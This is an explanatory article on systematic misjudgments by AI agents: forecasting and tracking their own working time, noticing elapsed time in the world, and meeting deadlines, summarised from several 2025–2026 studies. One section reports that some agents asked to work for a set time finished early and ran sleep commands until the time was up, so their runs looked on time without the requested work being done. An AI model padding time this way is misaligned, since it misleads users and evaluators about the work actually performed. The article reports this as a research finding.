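# Systematic misjudgments by text-trained agents acting in real environments

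## What changes when a language model acts instead of describing?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It learns much of what people have written about the world by training on trillions of words of web pages, code and scientific writing. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools to take actions and reading the results of those actions. The tools can be a terminal, a web browser, a shop account with money in it or a robot arm.

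A systematic misjudgment is an error in a consistent direction or of a consistent form, rather than one that scatters at random around the right answer. Agents make these errors when judging time, distance, physical size, quantity, cost and consequence, which a written account can leave vague but an action makes definite.

When an agent misjudges how long to wait for a delivery, its training on text is an obvious possible cause, because the model learned about deliveries by reading about them and never had to wait for one. But the agent may also misjudge the wait because it has no clock, because earlier events have dropped out of its memory, because later training rewarded haste, or because the surrounding software didn't show it the relevant fact. Telling these causes apart takes some knowledge of how developers build an agent.

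### How a model learns, first from text and then from other things

Training runs in stages, each starting from the model that the previous stage produced. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence set the stages out unusually fully in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which accompanied a family of six open models. In pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and has to predict the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. After each prediction the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, so that the token that really came next becomes likelier. The largest K2-Horizon model went through 15.1 trillion tokens this way, and the team credits this stage with most of the model's knowledge. (Not all of the text came from people. The team's own pipelines generated about 10 trillion tokens of pre-training material.)

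Pre-training rewards a language model for predicting how a text is likely to continue. On a web page about a parcel that "took about an hour", the model should predict "hour", and its prediction has no effect on the parcel. Researchers have long disagreed about whether text alone can supply grounding, a link between words or numbers and the things they stand for.

Raw pre-training text contains very few examples of an agent at work. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers now fill this gap with an intermediate stage called midtraining. In the team's recipe at NVIDIA, a tenth of the midtraining tokens came from records of earlier agents' work, covering more than a million runs and 30 million tool calls. The model practised predicting only the agent's side of each record, because including the tools' replies in the prediction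 task made the finished model worse. It therefore learned what an agent did after seeing a given reply, but had no direct practice at predicting what reply an action would bring. It was also still learning from records of what happened when other agents ran commands, rather than from running commands itself.

A pre-trained model may answer a question with three more questions, because questions sometimes follow one another in text. Developers then post-train the model on human feedback to make it more useful. Workers compare answers and pick the better one, and the developers train the model towards the kind of answer people prefer. A worker who compares two answers about a delivery, for example, is mostly judging the writing. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists this kind of comparison, called "preference selection", among the jobs that Anthropic gives to outside workers.

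In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The score can come from human preferences or from an automatic check on what the model did. Environment exposure begins with the second kind, where the model acts and experiences the results instead of reading about them. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the environments were sandboxes (sealed-off computers), search engines and simulated users, and a checking program scored each outcome. The K2 Team finished with another round of imitation, using recorded demonstrations chosen to repair remaining weaknesses. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes practice across roughly 120,000 environments for its coding agent alone.

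Developers add images at different stages of training. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports training on text and images together from pre-training onwards. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images in the training data for Claude Opus 5, with no video or audio. These figures are lower bounds in different units, so they do not show how much the model learned from each. "Text-trained" is therefore a matter of degree, and describes a model that learned most of what it knows from text, even if its developers later added images and practice in environments.

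### How software turns text into action

A language model that acts still produces only text, so another system has to carry out its actions. Claude Opus 5 outputs only text, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists text and images as that model's inputs and text as its only output.

That something is the harness, the software around the model that passes it observations, executes its tool calls and keeps its history. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) compresses the idea into an equation, "Agent = Model + Harness". *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) breaks the harness's work into steps:

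1. It sets up the instructions and the list of available tools.
2. It assembles the context: the task and everything that has happened so far.
3. It sends the context to the model, which writes a continuation.
4. It checks whether the continuation is a final answer or a request to use a tool.
5. If it is a request, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context.
6. If the context has grown too long, the harness condenses it. Then it goes back to step 2.

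The loop ends when the model writes a final answer in place of a tool call.

Step 6 exists because of the context window, which limits how much text and how many images a model can take into account at once. GPT-6 Astra's limit is 1,050,000 tokens, but a long job with many tool results can fill it. If the harness drops a detail when it condenses the history, the agent loses that detail unless it can look it up again.

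*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls a language model "a machine for continuing text" and stresses that everything it does depends on its context window. A model has no internal clock, so it can only guess how much time has passed unless the context contains two timestamps or some other sign of elapsed time. Similarly, it depends on the harness for information about the physical world, such as a parcel's weight, and for records such as an account's balance. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines, among other things, what information the model receives, which tools it may call, how observations return and when the work may stop. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, points out that changing the harness can improve an agent's performance without any change to the model. An agent's error is therefore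 not necessarily caused by its model, let alone by the text the model was trained on.

### A delivery, described and then ordered

Suppose a bakery needs 40 kilograms of flour by Friday morning. If the baker asks a model how to arrange this, it might suggest ordering from a local wholesaler a few days ahead, allowing for delays and checking the price before paying. This is decent advice even without a date, a sum of money or a waiting time, because the baker will supply them.

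Now give the model a purchasing tool and let it place the order itself. It has to write something like this:

`place_order(item="bread flour", quantity=40, deliver_by="Friday 06:00", pay_now=true)`

The agent has now filled in every field. Suppose the wholesaler sells flour in 25-kilogram sacks at €18 each, and the quantity field counts sacks. The agent has then bought a tonne of flour for €720, when two sacks for €36 would have been enough. If the model had written "40 sacks" in a paragraph of advice, the baker would very likely have noticed the mistake and corrected it.

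Suppose an agent orders a tonne of goods from a wholesaler, and the wholesaler's system returns the word "pending". Someone writing a guide can stop at "wait for confirmation", but the agent has to decide how long to wait before it checks again. If it treats twenty seconds without confirmation as a failure and sends the order again, two tonnes will be on their way. If the wholesaler loads the van at noon and accepts no cancellations after that, an agent that notices the mistake at one o'clock can't cancel the second order.

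Even an "order accepted" message does not show that the flour has arrived. Similarly, *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tool interface lets an agent operate cameras, robot arms and laboratory instruments, but does not ensure that the agent checks whether its actions had the intended effect.

All of the bakery's troubles could occur without any gap in the model's knowledge. If asked, the model could explain that wholesalers sell flour by the sack. But to act, it had to supply exact values at a particular moment, with no reader in between to fill in or correct them.

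### Acting "for the first time"

People sometimes describe agents as systems that have read about the world and are now acting in it for the first time. This description covers three different situations, and evidence about one may be of little use for understanding another.

A language model can sometimes complete tasks as an agent before it has been trained on records of agents at work. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran pre-trained models as agents by presenting each task as a log for the model to continue. The model wrote a thought and a command, the harness ran the command and added the output to the log, and the model continued from there. One of their own models, before its training included any agent records, solved about 10% of a set of software-repair tasks, though each attempt began with a few steps taken from a more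 fully trained model. Some models in these tests submitted their work before changing any files, or repeated the same command. After the next training stage, the model's success rate was 27%. That gain can't be credited to agent records alone, because the stage that introduced them also lengthened the training context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Agents can also misjudge when they act in an environment different from the ones they practised in. The K2 Team tested its largest model in a harness it had not practised in, a terminal session that stays open between commands, so that a command can hang. Before reinforcement learning, 12.9% of attempts contained a run of five or more turns in which the agent kept trying to interrupt or kill whatever was running. After reinforcement learning in other environments, the figure was 11.6%. It fell below 1% once the team added demonstrations from this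 harness, in which the usual response to an unchanged screen was to wait. The terminal records used in midtraining had contained 446 moments when the screen was unchanged, and the agent did not wait in any of them. This is one model and one harness, but the misjudgment can be traced to a gap in the examples of action more than to anything about prose.

The last case is an agent's first action with real stakes. An agent may have placed thousands of orders with simulated wholesalers before its first order with a real one. The text of the simulated and real orders can be identical, but the harness now connects the agent to the bakery's bank account, which can't be reset overnight like a practice environment. Experience in simulators may prepare an agent well or badly for this, depending on what the simulators left out and what their scoring rewarded.

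The agents of 2026 have learned from images, records of other agents' work and extensive practice in software environments, as well as from text. Most current evidence about their misjudgments therefore concerns unfamiliar environments and first encounters with real stakes. The mistakes such an agent makes in a shop or a kitchen are a poor test of what text alone can teach.

### Measuring a lean

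"Consistent direction" needs to be quantified. The measures below follow *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), which used them to compare how long agents predicted their own work would take with how long it actually took. They work equally well for distances and costs.

Suppose an agent makes $n$ estimates. Call the $i$-th estimate $F_i$ and the true value $T_i$. The forecast ratio is

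$$r_i = \frac{F_i}{T_i},$$

so 1 is perfect, 3 is a threefold overestimate and ⅓ a threefold underestimate. The bias is the geometric mean of these ratios:

$$\text{bias} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} r_i\right)^{1/n}.$$

The geometric mean of $n$ values is the $n$-th root of their product. It suits ratios because a threefold overestimate and a threefold underestimate cancel out. A bias above 1 means the estimates tend to be too high, and a bias below 1 means they tend to be too low.

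Cancelling has an obvious drawback, which is that an agent can be badly wrong in both directions and still show a bias of 1. The deviation prevents this by turning every miss into a factor of at least 1 before averaging:

$$\text{deviation} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \max\!\left(r_i, \frac{1}{r_i}\right)\right)^{1/n}.$$

The slope records whether estimates rise as the true values rise. It is the number $\beta$ in the straight line that best fits the data on logarithmic scales,

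$$\log F_i = \alpha + \beta \log T_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the line fails to capture. With a slope of 1, estimates grow in proportion to the truth. With a slope of 0, the agent might as well give the same guess every time.

Suppose an agent forecasts 10 minutes for each of three tasks, and the tasks take 2, 10 and 50 minutes. The forecast ratios are 5, 1 and 0.2. Their product is 1, so the bias is 1 and the agent looks perfectly balanced. The factors by which it missed are 5, 1 and 5, whose product is 25, and the cube root of 25 gives a deviation of about 2.9. The forecasts never move, so the slope is 0. A second agent, which always forecasts three times the true value, makes a useful comparison:

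| Agent | 2-minute task | 10-minute task | 50-minute task | Bias | Deviation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess every time | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2.9 | 0 |
| Always three times too high | 6 | 30 | 150 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The two agents' forecasts deviate by almost the same amount, but only the second agent's are easy to correct. It consistently overestimates by a factor of three, so a user who knows this can divide its forecasts by three. No multiplier can correct the first agent's forecasts, because they carry no information about which task is the long one. Describing an agent's estimates as "off by a factor of three" doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of error.

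These formulas need both an estimate and a true value. When an agent sends the same order twice because the screen shows "pending", there is no ratio to compute. The error is systematic in that it takes the same form each time, so the natural measure is how often the agent makes it, out of the number of chances it had.

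## Can agents judge how long their own work takes?

An agent's estimates of its own working time are a good place to start looking for systematic misjudgments, because they are easy to check. An experimenter can ask the agent how long a task will take, then time the work from outside the harness.

Users also encounter these errors in ordinary use. *coding agents sense of time*, a 2026 blog post, repeats one user's report that Claude estimated a phase of a software project at "6-8 hours of coding time" and finished it in about ten minutes, roughly a fortyfold overestimate. But people share stories like this because they are striking, so they are weak evidence of how large the usual error is.

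### Short tasks and misleading labels

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) tested four models on 68 short tasks, from a "hello world" program to a search engine for text patterns. Each model estimated how many seconds a task would take, then did it. For most tasks, the model wrote a single reply, usually in under 90 seconds, rather than working as an agent. The median forecast ratio was 6.1 for GPT-5 and 3.6 for GPT-4o.

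Two small open models tended to underestimate instead, with median estimates of 0.55 times the true time for OLMo3-7B and 0.78 times for Qwen3-8B. Their estimates had no detectable relation to the true times. OLMo3-7B guessed too high on easy tasks (1.79 times the true time) and far too low on very hard ones (0.39 times), as happens when estimates barely change from task to task.

GPT-5's estimates were somewhat informative, with a correlation of 0.55 between estimated and true times. To find out where this correlation came from, Garikaparthi assembled 11 pairs of tasks in which the harder-sounding task was faster. For example, a game-theory problem labelled "hard" took 19.3 seconds, while technical documentation labelled "medium" took 26.7. The harder-sounding tasks tended to have short, tightly specified answers, while the easier-sounding ones left the model room to write at length.

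GPT-5 correctly predicted which of two tasks would take it longer in 2 of 11 pairs. Random guessing would do that badly about 3% of the time, so GPT-5 was probably judging duration by apparent difficulty. The evidence is thin, though, because the other three models got 5 or 6 pairs right, about what chance would produce. In three of the pairs, the two times differed by less than 5%, and Garikaparthi elsewhere calls tasks that close near-identical.

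GPT-5's forecasts looked better when it reasoned for longer. Its median ratio was 7.8 at the lowest reasoning setting and 3.8 at the highest. Garikaparthi attributes this to the extra reasoning slowing the work, which brought the true times closer to estimates that were already too long.

Garikaparthi also asked the models how long they had taken, without giving them any timestamps. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for a typical 8-second reply, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for a 19-second one. In another test, with tools, GPT-5's forecasts for six jobs that each took about a minute were 6 to 26 times too long. GPT-4o failed four of the six after running for about ten minutes on each, and afterwards estimated that each of those runs had taken half a minute or less. Six jobs are too few to establish a rate, but they show that models can also underestimate how long they took.

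Telling GPT-5 about one of its errors seemed to help. It overestimated durations by an average factor of 13.2 on five tasks before the feedback and 2.3 on five tasks after it. The two sets of tasks were different, so some of the improvement may be luck. Similarly, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld found in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration* that students predicted better after learning how long a similar task had taken them.

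### Forecasts across 222 tasks

In October 2026, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested whether current agents could judge how long their own work takes on much longer tasks. Their AgentTime suite has 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from multiple-choice science questions to rebuilding whole programs and training small models. They ran each model in its developer's own harness: Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex.

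The study treats three skills separately: forecasting how long a task will take, estimating afterwards how long it took, and working for a requested length of time. (The "time horizon" in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a different quantity, which rates tasks by how long a human expert needs.)

Each agent read a task and forecast how many minutes it would need. In a separate session, the same agent did the task with no requested duration and no time limit. The time it took, its natural runtime, was the true value for judging the forecast.

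| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Bias | Deviation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | about 3 | 3.8 | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.12 |
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.89 |

The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents. The median natural runtime was 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol.

All three agents overestimate their own runtime overall, but only Sol does so consistently enough for this to explain much of its error. Dividing Sol's forecasts by three would make them considerably more accurate. Dividing by a constant does little for Fable or Astra. Fable's forecasts are only 1.3 times too high overall but are typically off by a factor of 2.6, so most of its error is scatter in both directions.

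### Why an earlier study found flat guesses

In August 2026 the same project had posted preliminary results that looked much worse on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*. The project tested Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex on tasks from ProgramBench, where an agent receives a finished program and its documentation and has to write a program that behaves the same way. Each agent had to print a forecast as its first line of output and then start work.

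Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both tended to guess about an hour and a half, whatever the program. Their slopes were only 0.24 and 0.19, respectively.

Opus 4.8 still appeared well calibrated, but mostly by luck, because its runs happened to last about as long as it usually guessed. Its forecasts averaged 99 minutes and its runs 85, and 64% of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual time. GPT-5.5's forecasts averaged 72 minutes and its runs 17.5, and only 1% of its forecasts were that close. On the programs Opus 4.8 finished in under 25 minutes, it overestimated about as badly as GPT-5.5 did.

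Slopes rose from near 0.2 on ProgramBench to near 1 on AgentTime two months later, probably largely because AgentTime covers a wider set of tasks. ProgramBench tasks are all of one kind, so a forecaster has to work out which of two similar jobs is longer. AgentTime mixes exam questions with jobs that take hours, so an agent can get a steep slope just by telling the kinds of task apart.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose three exam questions take 1, 2 and 4 minutes, and three programs take 32, 64 and 128 minutes. An agent guesses 4 minutes for every question and 128 minutes for every program:

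| | Questions | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| True times (minutes) | 1, 2, 4 | 32, 64, 128 |
| Forecasts (minutes) | 4, 4, 4 | 128, 128, 128 |
| Slope within the kind | 0 | 0 |

The slope for all six tasks together is 0.90, although the agent can't tell which question or which program will take longest. AgentTime's forecast slopes pool all 18 benchmarks in the same way. They show that agents can tell that a day's programming takes longer than an exam question, but not that agents have got better at the comparison that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed.

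The later agents were also newer models, and they were prompted for their forecasts in a separate session instead of at the start of the job. Nobody has run the old models on the new tasks with the new prompts, so how much each change contributed is unknown.

An agent's overall overestimate probably also depends on the mix of tasks tested. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were about 7 times too high on an early version of the AgentTime suite and about 3 times too high on the final one. Overestimates were largest on short tasks, such as exam questions, which made up 78 of the 235 tasks in the early version and 52 of the 222 in the final one.

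More information about the job did not make forecasts by Opus 5 or Sol consistently more accurate. The project gave the agents either the ProgramBench task description alone, the description and the documentation, or both plus a sandbox for trying out the program. Sol's forecasts got longer as it received more information.

### People tend to err the other way

The planning fallacy is the human tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take, even when similar tasks have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked psychology students when they would hand in their final-year theses. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had given as their best estimate.

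The students' predictions were still informative, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Sol's forecasts are also strongly biased but related to actual times. However, Sol overestimates how long work will take, while the students underestimated it.

To find out why students' predictions were too optimistic, Buehler and colleagues had them think aloud while predicting. About 71% of the thoughts were plans for the work ahead, and about 7% concerned past experience. In another experiment, students had to connect their past experience to a new assignment before predicting. Their predictions no longer tended to be too optimistic, but they missed by as many days as before, because they were now too long about as often as too short.

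People overestimate how long work will take when someone else is doing it. In one study, observers predicted that another student would take 8.5 days on average to finish a computer assignment. The students doing the assignment predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. Agents also overestimate, but they do so when forecasting their own work. This is roughly what one would expect if agents drew on written accounts of how long work takes people, though an error in the same direction is weak evidence for a shared cause.

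Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested that idea more directly. In 4,100 fresh sessions, they asked Fable 5 and Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable's estimates for the human were about four times its estimates for itself, and Sol's were about three times. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast engine for running Lua programs, Fable estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes for the human.

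So when asked about themselves, these agents estimate less time than they would for a human, but the reduction is often too small, and on short tasks there was none. That could help explain why short tasks had the worst overestimates. The pattern may also explain the blog post's fortyfold error, since a project plan doesn't usually specify who will do the work, and an agent writing one may give the time a human would need.

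People and agents may differ partly because "how long it takes" covers different things. A student's 55.5 days include sleep, other courses and putting off the thesis, whereas an agent usually works without a break until it stops.

People's estimates also depend on task length. *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration* (2008), which studied tasks of 1 to 15 minutes, reports that people tended to overestimate tasks under two minutes and underestimate longer ones. Garikaparthi's tasks took seconds, so people might well have overestimated them too. The contrast between agents and people is better supported for AgentTime, where the median runs took 6 to 13 minutes, a length people tended to underestimate.

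### Looking back without a clock

Estimating afterwards should be easier than forecasting, because the run has left a record. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took finished runs of 23 tasks and asked each agent how long it had spent, under five conditions that removed evidence step by step:

1. The agent could call a tool that reported the elapsed time.
2. It had its finished session and its ordinary tools, but no such clock.
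3. It had the session, with every tool switched off.
4. The model received a rebuilt transcript of the session, outside its harness.
5. The model received the transcript without timestamps, other explicit time cues or its own hidden reasoning.

The elapsed-time tool made the answers almost exact. Estimates changed little from the second condition to the fourth. An agent without a clock can still find time information in its transcript, such as file dates or a test report ending "Finished in 2.34s", and many agents searched for it.

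Estimates got much worse only in the last condition. Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. Astra at first gave no number in 29 of its 46 answers, which was arguably the best response because it no longer had the evidence to make an estimate.

Most of Sol's and Astra's error in that condition came from the ten science questions. Without those, the typical misses were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. Nearly all of the work on a science question is reasoning, and the last condition removed the reasoning along with the timestamps, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing the timestamps.

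Even so, agents with an ordinary log of their work come close to the right answer when they estimate afterwards how long it took. In Garikaparthi's tests, GPT-4o had nothing to read a time from and estimated that an 8-second reply had taken 42 seconds. Much of the error in these estimates therefore comes from missing timing information, which a harness can supply by putting timestamps in the record.

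### Working for as long as asked

To test the third skill, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko added the instruction "Please work on this task for a full [time]" to each task, with the time given in minutes or hours. Each agent did each task three times from scratch, and the requested time typically quadrupled from one run to the next, for example from 1.25 to 5 to 20 minutes. A run counted as on time if it ended within 5% of the requested time. The agents could check the time throughout.

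| Agent | Deviation of forecasts | Deviation from requested time | Runs on time | Change in runtime when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 4% | 1.9 times as long |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.8 | 1.8 | 39% | 5.0 times as long |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.9 | 1.2 | 63% | 12.1 times as long |

Fable made the best forecasts of the three but was by far the worst at working for a requested time. Astra kept to requested times very well, but its forecasts were typically off by nearly a factor of three.

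To finish at the requested time, an agent can note when it started, check the clock periodically, and keep working until the time is up. It doesn't need to know how long the task would otherwise take. To forecast how long a task will take, it has to judge how many steps the work will involve, how quickly it will produce them and how much will go wrong, and it can't get any of that from a clock in advance. An agent could also forecast a task perfectly and still miss the requested time by stopping as soon as the task was done.

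Fable's runs mostly followed that last pattern, taking roughly as long as the task needed regardless of how long the user had asked for. It exceeded the shortest requested durations in 79% of runs and stopped before the longest ones were up in 89%, typically after about a third of the requested time.

The agent's runtime followed the requested time more closely on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. The slope of runtime against requested time was 0.77 on these tasks, compared with 0.16 on the others. On one optimisation problem, the agent worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked for 10, 40 and 150, so it stopped early each time but worked longer when asked for more.

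Most of Astra's misses were small overruns, and most came on the shortest requests. A 75-second request leaves less than four seconds of leeway, so a single slow step can make a run late.

### Swapping the harnesses

Fable ran in Claude Code while Sol and Astra ran in Codex, so the harness might have caused some of the gap. The difference between Sol and Astra has to come from the models, since they shared a harness. To check the harness's effect on Fable's results, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks.

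| Model and harness | Runs on time | Slope of runtime against request |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 5% | 0.07 |
| Fable 5.1 in Codex | 1% | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Claude Code | 27% | 0.78 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 61% | 0.92 |

These slopes compare runs of the same task, so they avoid the pooling problem that affects the forecasts. Changing the harness moved either model's slope by about 0.15, while changing the model moved the slope by about 0.7.

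The harness still affected punctuality, since Astra was on time less than half as often in Claude Code as in Codex. Some of that drop may have come from the connection, because the swapped runs went through OpenRouter, which relays requests to different companies' models. When the researchers repeated 20 of Astra's Codex runs through OpenRouter, 7 were on time, compared with 12 over the direct connection. The swapped runs also covered only requests of up to 80 minutes.

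An agent with a clock can still be very late. In one run, Fable in Codex was asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question but reasoned for ten minutes before it checked the time. It wrote that it was checking the clock to pace itself against the requested time, but it answered only after 15 minutes. On the hardest questions in both harnesses, Fable counted the requested time from its first clock check instead of from the start of the job.

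It is not known why the models differ so much. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that the ability could come from reinforcement learning that stresses instructions about duration, but they did not test this.

### On time, but not working

An agent can also run for the requested time without working for all of it. The researchers read transcripts of on-time runs on tasks that involved tools. Astra was still working near the end in 11 of its 49 runs. In 24 it was re-checking earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. In the other 14 it appeared to have finished and then ran a sleep command, which does nothing for a set period, until the time was up. Sol ran a sleep command in 3 of its 13 on-time runs. Fable was still working in all 4 of its on-time runs, though that is a very small sample.

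An agent that sleeps until the hour is up is, if anything, keeping time accurately rather than misjudging it. But the user asked for an hour of work, and measuring only elapsed time would count these runs as successes.

The extra time often made no difference to the result. On nearly two thirds of tasks, an agent got the same score when asked to work for the longest time as when asked to work for the shortest, and the score rose on only about a quarter. But on one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

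Agents also leave useful time unused when they are given a time limit instead of a requested duration. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 665 runs by seven models on research-engineering tasks with limits of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of the runs, the agent chose to stop, typically after about a third of the time allowed. Stopping early broke no instruction, but when the same model had a similar score on the same task in another run and kept working, it gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on average by the deadline.

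Time seems to have played little part in agents' decisions to stop. They usually stopped just after submitting a piece of work, whether or not it had improved their score. In 87% of the runs they chose to end, they finished by saying the work was complete, and in 3% they mentioned the time. They checked the clock in only about one run in ten.

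## Do agents notice time passing in the world around them?

An agent can usually work out afterwards how long its own job took from the timestamps in its log, but events elsewhere leave fewer traces. The model's context changes only when a message or a tool result arrives. If a hotel sells its last room while the agent is reasoning or the user is away, the context will still show the room as free. An agent that relies on its context alone is in effect assuming that nothing changes between its own steps.

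An agent that misjudges how much the world has changed since it last checked may reuse a stale result, or it may fetch something again that can't have changed, such as the radius of the Earth. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem "temporal blindness" and introduces a test called TicToc to measure it.

### The same question after two minutes and after two days

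TicToc has 76 scenarios, in each of which the agent has tools for looking things up and sometimes for acting too. In a typical conversation the user asks for some information, the agent fetches it, and the user later asks a follow-up question that the earlier result could answer. There are 1,864 conversations, each in three versions that differ only in the time that passes before the last question. The gaps depend on how quickly the information changes:

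| Information | Example | Average short gap | Average medium gap | Average long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-changing | An airline's baggage policy | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| In between | Whether a library book is on the shelf | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Fast-changing | The price in a live auction | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

In the library scenario, suppose a user asks about a book at 10:00 on Monday, and the catalogue shows one copy on the shelf. The user then asks whether the book is available to borrow. If this second question comes at 10:02, the agent should answer from the result it already has. If it comes on Wednesday morning, someone may have borrowed the book, so the agent should check the catalogue again. The words of the conversation are the same in both cases.

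For each version, at least five people chose between a direct answer and a new tool call, and Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 versions with a clear preference. A model's score is the average of how often it calls the tool when people wanted a call and how often it answers directly when people wanted a direct answer. An agent that never checks again gets the two-minute question right and the two-day question wrong, so it would score 50%, the same as guessing. An agent that always checks would also score 50%.

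Without timestamps, nothing in the context distinguished a two-minute gap from a two-day one, and the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. Stating the gap outright ("2 minutes passed") made no difference for most models and added at most 4 points for a few, so subtracting one time from another wasn't the main difficulty.

Timestamps made most models call the tool more often, whether or not people thought a call was needed. Models also made more calls in longer conversations, even when the time gaps were similar, as if more turns meant an older result. Cheng and colleagues found that the Qwen3 models' reasoning mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases.

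The comparison somewhat favours the human judges, who saw all three gaps for each conversation and had instructions stressing that time mattered. A one-line reminder about elapsed time had little or no effect on the models. A longer prompt gave examples, such as a soil-moisture reading that is still good after five minutes but not after four days. It helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially and most other models very little. o3 and o4-mini date from 2025, and current agents may do better.

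Further training worked much better than prompting. Cheng and colleagues trained five open models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, to favour responses that people had preferred over ones they had rejected. They trained the models on 50 scenarios and tested them on the other 26, where all five improved greatly. The training data consisted entirely of written conversations, which is evidence that models can learn from text when to check again, without ever having to wait for anything.

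### Judging time by the amount of text

A model without a clock can still use text length as a rough measure of time. Wang, Bai and colleagues (*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, 2025) asked six open models which of two chatbot replies had taken longer to generate. With no other clues, the models correctly picked the longer reply in 67% to 92% of cases.

The researchers then added misleading evidence by giving each reply's length in tokens and timestamps showing that the longer reply had taken less time. The two smallest models followed the timestamps in only 13% and 16% of cases, while two models trained to reason at length followed them in 94% and 99%. Those two could clearly use a timestamp when the question was about duration, but the final question in TicToc doesn't mention time, so the model has to recognise that the timestamps matter.

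Wang and colleagues also found some adaptation to urgency. When a user claimed to be in a hurry, the models' answers were on average 5% to 11% shorter, depending on the question set, and about as accurate. The models may have done this only because "quick" and "brief" are associated in ordinary language. In another test, four models searched a grid for a bomb while each token of reasoning used up time on a countdown they could see. Two reasoned more briefly as the time ran out. A third was brief throughout, and the fourth cut its reasoning sharply after the first step even when there was no bomb.

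### Missing a deadline with a good offer on the table

The bomb game showed the remaining time at every step. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, tested what happens when agents don't see it. Two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, one playing a hiring manager and the other a candidate, had four, five or six minutes to agree on a job package. Each message used up the time it would take to say aloud.

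When the agents learned the time limit only at the start, 4% of pairs reached a deal. When every message showed the time remaining, 32% did. When the limit was a number of messages instead of a length of time, at least 98% did.

The agents without a countdown had enough time to reach a deal. Their messages averaged 93 words, or about 37 seconds of speech, so even the four-minute limit allowed about six messages. Pairs limited to five messages reached a deal 99% of the time. Offers were about equally good with and without the countdown, but agents accepted 4.5% of them with it and only 0.6% without it. Agents without the countdown mostly kept bargaining until time ran out.

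A countdown wasn't the most effective aid, either. Pairs reached more deals when each message carried a note to "act with urgency", although the note gave no times at all. Such a note makes the judgement for the agent, which no longer has to work out that time is short. Telling agents to keep track of the time themselves had mixed results:

| Share of pairs reaching a deal | Total time given once | Told to track time | Countdown |
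|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 14% | 35% |

The lack of a clock therefore explains part of the failure, though how much depends on the model. The countdown brought a statistically clear improvement in five of ten model configurations. Several of the others reached so few deals under any condition that the test couldn't isolate the effect of time. Sehgal and colleagues didn't test people, who might also do badly if they heard the deadline only once.

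### Scheduling an action is not the same as getting the result

*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 600 tasks in a simulated home where temperature, humidity, light and air quality keep changing while the agent works. GPT-5.1, the strongest model overall, completed 86% of the feasible requests to set a device directly, but between 56% and 72% of the feasible requests to schedule something for later, depending on the kind of scheduling.

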